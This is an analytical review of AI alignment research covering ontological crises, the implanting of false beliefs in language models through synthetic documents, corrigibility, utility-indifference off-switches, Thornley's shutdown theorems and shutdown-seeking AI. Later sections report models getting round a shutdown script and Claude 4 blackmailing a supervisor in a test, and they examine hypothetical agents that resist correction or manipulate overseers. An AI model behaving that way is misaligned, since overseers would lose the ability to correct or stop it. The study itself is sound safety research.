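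An agent can also be dangerous when it has only a tiny chance of success. A commenter on Armstrong's ranking imagined an AI that cares only about moving a speck of dust on a distant planet, and only if the planet meets a very unlikely condition. With nothing else to care about, it would still try to take over the universe in case the speck was there.

None of this helps with an incoherent concept. The agent can calculate how many souls each action would save in the possible worlds that contain souls, but no possible world contains the barber who shaves all and only those who don't shave themselves.

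Suppose an agent wants to hire a villager to shave everyone in the village who doesn't shave themselves, and no one else. Until it notices the contradiction, it can pursue this goal in the ordinary way, perhaps by advertising the job. Once it has proved that such a barber is impossible, it might leave a one-in-a-million chance that the proof is mistaken, but it would still need to know which action makes the barber more likely. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so by assuming that the barber exists, the agent could prove both that action A is better than action B and that B is better than A. It therefore needs a new concept, such as a barber who shaves everyone *else* in the village who doesn't shave themselves.

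Arbital suggests that people face something like this with free will. They feel it is essential to moral responsibility, yet it seems impossible to define coherently. If so, even if they still slightly believe in free will, that belief can't guide their actions, and they have to find a coherent idea to replace it.

### How people cope

LessWrong's wiki calls the loss of religious faith a clear example of an ontological crisis in a human being. A believer's goals can suddenly seem pointless, and the person has to rebuild them. Wei Dai doubts that this is much of a crisis, because a world of gods, oneself, other people and dumb matter isn't very different from the same world without gods, and a world of particles is far less like either of them.

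A commenter replied that losing faith makes a huge difference to someone who derived every duty from the single principle that we ought to do what God wants, because that person goes from having one basic principle to having none. Probably few believers' motives depend on one principle, though, since parents who lose their faith generally go on feeding their children. Another commenter described two weeks of depression after concluding that life had no point. They then decided that they cared about things simply because of how they were built, and reported loving life more than before. That is only one person's story, but it sounds much like what Arbital calls a rescue.

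According to Wei Dai, people have mostly avoided the deeper crisis by not updating the ontology their values use. They still treat themselves, other people and objects as basic, and turn to physics when they need a better prediction. A doctor can use a scanner that depends on quantum mechanics and still think of the patient as a person in pain, without having to say which particle movements make up the pain.

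Gillis argues that radical science requires openness to changes in values. A less dramatic reading of the human evidence is that people may have done radical science while keeping it largely separate from what they value. An AI could perhaps do the same, using one level of description for its goals and others for its engineering. According to Arbital, realistic agents will probably need a map with many levels, but nobody has proposed a formal account of how to reason with one, even with unlimited computing power.

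Wei Dai doesn't expect the human solution to last if minds can copy themselves or merge into groups without clear boundaries. He thinks it possible that no principled translation of human values exists, because evolution built the models they depend on haphazardly. One commenter thought there would instead be too many acceptable translations and no basis for choosing between them. De Blanc's corridor, where several maps do about equally well, fits the commenter's view better.

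### False beliefs planted in language models

Crises like these can happen only if the agent notices that its old picture is wrong. In recent experiments, researchers taught language models something false and tested whether the models noticed.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, normally one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. The facts ranged from plausible to absurd:

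- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- false but conceivable earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

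The most successful method was to train the model further on a mix of 40,000 generated documents that treated the false fact as true and 40,000 ordinary web pages. It worked better than telling the model the fact in a prompt or directly editing parts of the network.

The models trained on documents used the false facts in related tasks. One that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used that temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. Most of the beliefs also survived when the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, and when a second model argued against the beliefs over four turns. The prompted models gave up their beliefs much more readily.

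The egregious beliefs were brittle. For example, the model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

To test the effect of longer reasoning, Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before it answers. Two were egregious, two were subtle and two were earlier events. The researchers told the model to think critically and varied how long it thought, up to 1,200 tokens (several hundred words). Averaged over the six facts, more thinking made almost no difference. In one answer, the model mentioned that the common advice for cakes was 350°F but settled on 450°F. It rarely reversed a view it had stated early in its reasoning.

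They also looked for signs of disbelief inside a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which they had implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity picked out most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The classifiers' successes don't prove that the model disbelieved those facts, because the classifiers may have picked up quirks of the artificial documents.

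Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe whatever fact appears in a special part of its prompt. They tested it on false facts it hadn't seen in training and counted how often it acted on the fact without mentioning its source. On simple questions, it did this 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. Its beliefs were weaker under pressure than those of models trained on one fact each, but those models lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as the Ondari River.

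These results are evidence against the idea that a model can see through a false picture of the world just by thinking a bit longer. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. A few hundred words of reasoning is very little, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives models no incentive to criticise their deeply held beliefs. A more capable system with its own instruments could check the temperature of an oven. But Slocum and colleagues also found that the method worked better on larger models, and we would expect it to work worse on them if greater capability were already enough to undo it.

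The experiments also implanted facts rather than goals, and Slocum and colleagues say they didn't test beliefs about values. Researchers could teach a model that a fictional substance exists, train it to want more of the substance, and then try to correct the belief to see whether the model drops the goal, looks for a substitute, or keeps the old belief.

### Are human concepts more exposed than paperclips?

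A goal like making diamonds can be defined fairly precisely. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon, so carbon-14 qualifies even though it has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. It scores how long carbon atoms spend bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. Designers could similarly define a paperclip by its shape and alloy. New physics might still undermine such definitions, but the designers would know fairly well what a translation into the new theory should preserve.

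"Person" is much harder. Arbital's example is the chimpanzee, which has some of the mental abilities of a typical person but not others. Knowing every fact about its brain wouldn't settle how much we should care about it. An agent that redefines "person" in terms of brain regions or abilities answers that question, perhaps without noticing it. AI systems raise further cases. *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology* (Kulveit, 2025) argues that AIs don't need the human idea of a separate self, tied to a single instance, but may acquire it because people shape them to resemble humans.

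"Consent" depends on "person". If a woman agrees to an experiment and someone then makes a thousand copies of her, it isn't clear whether the copies have agreed too. Consent also has to be free, and a superintelligence might be able to predict which wording would get almost anyone to agree. If the strong notion of free will is incoherent, an agent can't respect consent that requires it, and has to work out which kinds of influence leave a choice free enough.

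A translation that preserves only behaviour could lose what matters about "wellbeing". Suppose an agent's old model distinguishes a mind that feels well from one that only acts as if it does, and the two respond identically to everything the agent does. De Blanc's method has no basis for telling them apart, just as it had none for telling the saved from the lost.

Science probably won't abandon these concepts the way it abandoned souls and caloric. People exist, some of them are happy, and a better theory of the brain is more likely to explain this than to deny it. The greater risk is that there are many ways to translate these concepts into the new theory, and much depends on the choice. According to Arbital, such problems should arise well before an AI discovers new physics, since just finding a more efficient way to represent things could cause them. An AI that studied minds closely, or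 built new kinds, would soon encounter cases that the word "person" had never had to cover.

A powerful optimiser would also seek those cases out. Suppose it wants as many people as possible and has the resources to support either a million humans or a billion very simple minds. If its new definition counts each simple mind as more than a thousandth of a person, it will support the simple minds and no humans. A paperclip maximiser might likewise make clips too small to hold paper, though no lives depend on whether those count as paperclips.

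## Whether deference, shutdown and restraint are exceptions

People who worry about powerful AI often want it to accept correction and shutdown, and to leave some of its abilities undeveloped. Many of these goals mention the agent's own mind, as "be stupid" does. If high intelligence were incompatible with these goals but not with others, a machine could stably want paperclips but not stably want to defer to its makers. The orthogonality thesis would then fail for the goals people most need it to cover, much as Christiano feared.

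To show that the exceptions cluster in this way, we would need to find that safety goals fail more often than ordinary goals. It also matters how they fail. A goal is unstable if an intelligent agent that has it will eventually lose either the goal or its intelligence. If the agent can keep both but achieves less than it otherwise would, the goal is only a handicap.

### Restraint about one's own mind

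Armstrong's restricted thesis doesn't cover the goal "do not improve yourself", because that goal refers to the agent's own intelligence. But a highly intelligent machine with this goal has no reason to become less intelligent, and goal-content integrity gives it a reason to keep the goal. The goal is therefore compatible with high intelligence, though a less intelligent machine that has it won't become highly intelligent by improving itself.

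How much a machine loses through restraint depends on its competition. If a rival starts out equally productive and improves by 5% a year while the machine doesn't improve, the rival will be about 2.65 times as productive as the machine after 20 years. Without a rival, the machine only gets less done than it could have.

A rule against self-improvement has to be worded carefully. Suppose the machine loses one unit of utility for each improvement it ever undergoes, and expects its owners to upgrade it ten times. It might improve itself once to learn how to stop them, because losing one unit is better than losing ten. A rule that forbids the machine to improve itself *now*, whatever happens later, avoids this. Whoever writes the rule would also have to decide whether the machine may build a cleverer helper.

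Designers might also want a machine not to model its overseers, since it is hard to manipulate people one can't predict. This is a goal not to know something that matters to nearly all the machine's work. To tidy an office, for example, it has to guess what its owner counts as tidy. A more intelligent machine would learn more about its owner from each instruction, so greater intelligence makes the goal harder to keep, though it gives the machine no reason to abandon it.

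The goal also conflicts with honesty, because a machine has to predict what people will conclude from its words to avoid misleading them. Designers may therefore do better to let the machine model its overseers but have it make some decisions as if it didn't.

Both goals have drawbacks, and the second has loopholes, but neither is unstable in the way "be stupid" is. A goal can also refer to the agent that holds it without being unstable in this way, as "become as good at chess as possible" and "be as clever as possible" both do.

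### Why a machine would resist correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a paper that Yudkowsky and Armstrong co-wrote, call an agent corrigible if it does at least the following:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers.
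- It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds other agents.

Goal-content integrity, the tendency to preserve one's current goals, works against deference, shutdown and restraint. Suppose programmers want a machine to plant oaks but accidentally give it the goal of planting pines. When they try to correct the mistake, the machine can predict that the correction would lead to fewer pines. As with the dopamine machine, knowing what its programmers wanted doesn't make it adopt that goal. It may plant oaks until it is strong enough to prevent the correction.

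Making a machine uncertain about its goal may not make it accept correction. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine that knows it should maximise people's inner satisfaction but has to find out what satisfies them. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. This is because it is uncertain only about the facts its goal depends on, and the mistake is in the rule that determines which facts matter.

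Penalising deception doesn't solve the problem either. A machine that still gains from misleading its programmers has a reason to look for methods that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare such a penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They think it is a mistake to build a system that searches for ways to harm people, even if one expects the search to fail.

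A view associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky worked, holds that designers have to add deference to a capable agent as an exception. An agent that pursues a goal effectively chooses actions for their consequences, and most outcomes it could pursue are more likely if it keeps running with the same goal. Deference doesn't follow from pursuing those outcomes, and if designers add it, the agent may use its skill at getting around obstacles to get around it too. Yudkowsky has called corrigibility "anti-natural" to this kind of reasoning.

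The argument explains why designers shouldn't expect deference to appear by itself, but an agent can also want to defer. Yudkowsky's own payment test suggests that this is possible. If someone paid you enough to leave a button alone and go home when it lit up, you could easily do so. Deferring becomes difficult when the agent also wants something that the button would interrupt.

### Making a machine indifferent to its off-switch

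Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI wired to explosives, with someone ready to detonate them at the first sign of defection. A superintelligent AI could defeat this safeguard by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. He therefore considered making the AI indifferent to detonation, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* gives three requirements for an off-switch of this kind. The AI shouldn't want to prevent anyone from using the switch, shouldn't want to cause anyone to use it, and should want to preserve the switch even when the AI can modify itself. Soares and colleagues set much the same requirements, and add that the AI must shut down when someone presses the button and otherwise pursue its normal goal. They also want any agents the AI builds to obey shutdown commands.

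In their model, the agent acts, sees whether someone has pressed the button, then acts again. It has a normal utility function, $U_N$, the programmers' first attempt to describe what they want, and a shutdown utility function, $U_S$, which favours shutting down. The problem is how to combine them.

Suppose the agent's work is worth 100 if it can finish, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. By spending effort that reduces the value of the work to 90, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. If someone presses the button, the agent gets a fixed reward for shutting down. Its expected utility depends on the size of that reward:

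| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Work to prevent a press | Work to cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 83 | 27 |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | 189 |

An agent whose work is worth 100 protects itself from shutdown if the reward for being shut down is 20. If the reward is 200, it tries to get people to shut it down, perhaps by frightening them. If the reward is 100, it leaves the shutdown button alone. But if luck then raises the value of its work to 1,000, leaving the button alone is worth 550 and preventing a press is worth about 900, so the reward has to change along with the agent's prospects.

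Soares and colleagues use a version of Armstrong's method to do this. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is $U_N$. If somebody does, it is $U_S + f(a_1)$, where $a_1$ is the agent's earlier action and

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

The correction term $f$ adds the utility the agent would have expected from its normal work and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up anything to change the odds of a press. After a press, the correction is fixed, and the agent can do best by shutting down.

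The agent also has no reason to make sure its machines can shut down. Suppose it is writing software for cranes, and adding a safe stop reduces the value of its normal work from 100 to 99. If someone presses the button, $U_S$ is 0 if the cranes stop safely and −1,000 if they keep swinging. With the safe stop, the correction is 99 and the agent's total is 99. Without it, the correction is 1,100, which cancels the loss and leaves a total of 100. The agent would therefore leave out the safe stop however much damage the cranes might cause.

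The agent also has an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so that just watching the toss is worth 5. The agent can also build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Then the coin has landed heads in every case where the button isn't pressed, so the agent values the arm at 10. An agent that can't reach its button might plan to do something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

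Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might prevent the manipulation. They find the crane problem harder, because an agent that behaves exactly as if nobody will ever press the button won't use any resources to prepare for it. Armstrong's own version avoids that failure but makes the agent take bad gambles. Even a perfect formula would need a definition of shutting down. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every crane at once could hurt people, but dismantling the building safely could take days.

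The agent with the arm keeps its goal and pursues it well, so its misbehaviour shows that the programmers chose the wrong formula. The crane problem is closer to a real exception. An agent that rewrites its own code would make no effort to preserve its shutdown behaviour, so it could lose its deference as it improved. But this instability is a flaw in one formula, and Soares and colleagues don't prove that every formula must have it.

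### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, looks for the assumptions that cause the trouble in a wider class of agents. In his basic case, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. These choices affect only the chance of a press. His first theorem concerns agents that meet six conditions:

- Their preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
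- If they like X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, they like X at least as much as Z.
- They think at least one step ahead.
- They prefer a higher chance of whatever they prefer.
- They don't mind shifting probability between options they like equally.
- They don't care, for its own sake, whether they have tried to interfere with the button.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what will happen without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what will happen after one.

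The second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have a preference between a short run and a long one. Thornley imagines an agent that runs for a short or a long time, discovers between 0 and 5 facts, and prefers more facts for a given running time. If it likes a short run with 3 facts exactly as much as a long run with 2, it must prefer a short run with 4 facts to that long run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs are ties, and the agent has a preference in the rest.

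The third theorem concerns patience. A useful fact-finder should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. Given a couple of natural assumptions, it will then give up those 50 facts if that lets it prevent a shutdown and discover 101 afterwards. A more patient agent would give up more to prevent a shutdown. Making agents impatient would reduce this problem but also make them less useful.

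Training an agent to dislike interfering with the button violates the last condition on the list, but Thornley doubts anyone could rely on it. An agent that learns not to block people from reaching the button might still build a decoy button or persuade someone else to block them. Its aversion might also be strong enough to prevent interference in every training situation, but the agent could later meet an opportunity good enough to outweigh it.

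In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that these theorems leave out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. An AI that hears an urgent request to shut down likewise learns that people expect it to do harm. If it cares about avoiding a catastrophe, it may now prefer to stop, and if it cares about what people want, it won't be indifferent to whether it has defied them. Thorstad accepts that AIs may not always do what people want, but thinks this falls far short of showing that they would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

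That is a fair objection to treating the theorems as a prediction. It is less useful to designers who want an off-switch in case the AI *doesn't* care about people. The machine with the mistaken goal of planting pines would learn from the warning only that someone was about to interrupt its planting.

### An agent that doesn't mind how long it runs

Thornley's second and third theorems also assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People's preferences often seem to be incomplete. Someone torn between becoming a teacher and becoming a carpenter may stay torn when the carpentry job offers another euro a week. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra euro would have made them prefer carpentry.

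Thornley proposes giving agents gaps like this between histories of different lengths. The fact-finder would still prefer 5 facts to 4 when both histories end at noon, or when both end at midnight. But it would have no preference between any history that ends at noon and any that ends at midnight, so it would have no reason to give anything up for more time. In 2024 he mentioned giving up completeness only as work in progress, and he developed the idea with colleagues in 2025.

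In 2026 Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others tested it in simple grid games, which Thorstad describes. The agent moves between squares to collect coins, and can reach a button that extends the game. The researchers scored it on two measures:

- **Neutrality** is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available length. With two lengths, a 50–50 split scores 1 bit, and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47.
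- **Usefulness** is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, on average, given the length of the game.

The agents came close to the maximum on both. This is the best evidence that designers can train a form of neutrality about shutdown, though only in very small worlds.

Thorstad objects that the agents' "safety tax" is high. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary agent extends the game and gets 100 coins. A neutral agent averages 50.5, yet still gets a perfect score for usefulness. With two equally likely lengths, the neutral agent always averages at least half of what the best policy would get, but with ten it could average as little as a tenth.

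Being neutral about how long it runs reduces a robot's usefulness most when there are harmless reasons to keep running. For example, a neutral robot might not recharge its battery. If people alone could affect how long it ran, neutrality would not make it less useful.

It is less clear whether the gaps would last. Taylor argued that intelligence pushes agents towards having a single utility function, and an agent with gaps can end up with something worse than it started with. If it prefers A+ to A but has no preference between either of them and B, it might swap A+ for B and then B for A. But it can avoid this by remembering what it has turned down and never accepting anything worse than that. So an intelligent agent has a reason to plan carefully, but it doesn't have to fill in the gaps. Nobody has shown that such an agent would keep the gaps while rewriting its own mind.

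### Wanting nothing but shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose AIs whose only final goal is being shut down. Obstacles would block the shutdown, and people would remove them in return for useful work. For example, designers who fear that an AI will learn to hack could lock its shutdown button in a safe that opens only with a cryptographic code. An AI that can't hack would do useful work to gain access to the safe. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down instead of attacking anyone.

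They think the goal of shutting down avoids the problem of Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, because an agent that has shut down can't do anything else. An agent with this goal also can't wrongly believe it has succeeded, since any agent that is thinking can be sure it hasn't shut down.

Soares and colleagues warned that agents whose goal is to be shut down would manipulate people into doing it. Goldstein and Robinson answer that this is at least a safe way to fail. If an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures so that people will turn it off, they can turn it off and design the next one better. They might also shut it down slowly, by gradually reducing its computing power, so that misbehaving gets it shut down no sooner than doing its job would. This answer is less convincing for a more capable AI, which might do something irreversible to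 make people shut it down.

An AI whose goal is to shut down might also build helpers that don't want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to make these helpers safe because, like people, it would worry about helpers with the wrong goals. But it has reason to worry only about whether they might stop it from shutting down, since nothing they do once it is off can frustrate its goal.

Goldstein and Robinson's proposal gives the clearest case that a highly intelligent agent can want to be shut down, and goal-content integrity protects that desire. But they concede that the AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, so it isn't corrigible. Like the machine that wants to be stupid, it keeps its goal until it succeeds and then loses its intelligence, and its designers want this kind of instability.

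They also suggest that the goal would be fairly easy to train, because designers could reward an AI each time it presses a shutdown button. They report no experiments, and they note that the AI might come to care about pressing the button instead of shutting down. It could then disconnect the button and press it forever.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has proposed making corrigibility the agent's only goal. This avoids the conflict in the shutdown model, because the agent has no other goal for deference to interfere with. Such an agent would pay for safe stops on its cranes, since its only goal is to keep people able to correct it. Unlike the shutdown-seeker, it should let its overseers deliberately give it another goal, so its corrigibility would be stable against accidents but not against its overseers' decisions.

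Of these proposals, Harms's therefore has the best claim to address stability, but it doesn't prove that an agent could have the goal in the required form, or that anyone could train an agent to have it. Someone would still have to define correction precisely enough to distinguish helping people change their minds from changing their minds for them. Harms has since criticised the proposal.

### Whether larger models resist more

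*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether language models object to changes in their values, and whether larger models object more. It estimated how much each model valued various outcomes, including reversals of its own preferences. It then measured the correlation between each reversal's severity and how much the model valued it. A low score means that the model tends to value more severe reversals less.

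The scores fell as model size increased, as one would expect if larger models have firmer goals and a preference for keeping them. But *Utility Engineering* cautions that the results don't indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

Part of the trend could also come from noise. If small models answer less consistently, their correlations will be closer to zero even if they dislike reversals just as much. In the standard statistical model, the observed correlation is

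$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of the variation in the two measures that aren't noise. Suppose the true correlation is −0.6 for every model. If both shares are 0.25 in a small model and 0.9 in a large one, the observed correlations are −0.15 and −0.54. The large model looks much more opposed to change, although the only difference is that its answers are more consistent.

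A model's stated preferences are also only weak evidence of what it would do. A person may hate the thought of losing their deepest values and still leave quietly when fired.

Shutdown tests measure how models behave. Thorstad describes a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which Thorstad calls the three most capable, got round the shutdown and answered further problems 88% to 95% of the time.

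But the researchers had not told the models to allow the shutdown. When they did, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others reduced its resistance to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely when the instructions explained how to allow the shutdown. They also did not resist when they learned that the purpose was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

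The more capable models resisted most when nobody had told them to comply, but two of the three complied almost perfectly when told to. This fits a conflict between instructions better than a settled desire to survive. Some models can still resist in some situations. In a 2025 test with a fictional scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 blackmailed a supervisor to prevent its shutdown. None of these tests shows that a model would abandon a goal of deferring to people as it became more intelligent.

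There are also mathematical arguments that training will tend to produce resistance to shutdown. Thorstad discusses one by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They consider an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or move to a state it can keep returning to. For any reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of these two outcomes gives one that favours staying on, provided the agent is patient enough. If training makes all such functions equally likely, adding more states of this kind makes the agent less and less likely to choose shutdown.

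Thorstad rejects the assumption that all the ways a model could extend its training to new cases are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. He seems right. Counting conceivable goals has a similar problem, since most of them have no pattern that training would produce.

Avoiding shutdown also does not have to lead to seizing power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that Turner and colleagues, whose earlier theorems inspired this work, only conjecture that agents would gather resources at others' expense.

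### The comparison with ordinary goals

Ordinary goals can produce the same conflict as the shutdown button. Suppose a machine's goal is to win a chess tournament, and its owners also want it to be neutral about whether the organisers abandon the tournament because of a storm. If it expects to win, it has a reason to keep the tournament going. If the owners use Soares and colleagues' correction, it may gain a reason to get the tournament abandoned whenever it is losing. The problem arises because the machine has to be neutral about something that would interrupt another of its goals, whether or not safety is involved.

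Many safety goals have this structure, because people want machines that are both useful and easy to stop. To that extent these goals form a cluster, but only as designs that are difficult to get right. The paperclip maximiser avoids the difficulty because its only goal is to make paperclips. An agent that wanted only to be shut down would avoid it too.

The comparison is also uneven because researchers have spent more than a decade looking for flaws in shutdown proposals, while hardly anyone has scrutinized proposals for an impartial chess player. A fair test would match safety goals with ordinary goals of the same structure and complexity, train the same models on both, and see which goals lasted as the models improved.

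The table gives the position for the main safety goals, with three ordinary goals for contrast:

| Goal | Class of exception, if any | Unstable or costly? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not improve yourself | Falls under Armstrong's exclusion | Stable, but costly against rivals | Informal argument |
| Do not model your overseers | Requires ignorance | Costly, and harder to keep as intelligence grows | Informal argument |
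| Do your work, but accept shutdown | None of the three classes | Unstable under the 2015 formula; open for other designs | Strong for that formula; weak for a general limit |
| Have no preference about how long you run | None known | Sometimes costly; lasting stability unknown | Theorems, and training in small grid games |
| Be shut down | Refers to the agent itself | The goal lasts, but the agent doesn't | Good argument for existence; no experiments on training |
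| Accept correction, and want nothing else | None known | Possibly stable, except against the overseers | Weak |
| Protect human wellbeing | Terms may need translating | Stable only if the translation keeps what matters | Thought experiments |
| *Ordinary:* make paperclips | None known | Stable if the agent judges changes by its present goal | Good theoretical argument; untested in powerful agents |
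| *Ordinary:* become as good at chess as possible | Refers to the agent itself, but harmlessly | Stable on the same condition | Informal argument |
| *Ordinary:* win the tournament, but don't mind if it stops | None of the three classes | Same problem as accepting shutdown | Follows from the same formal model |
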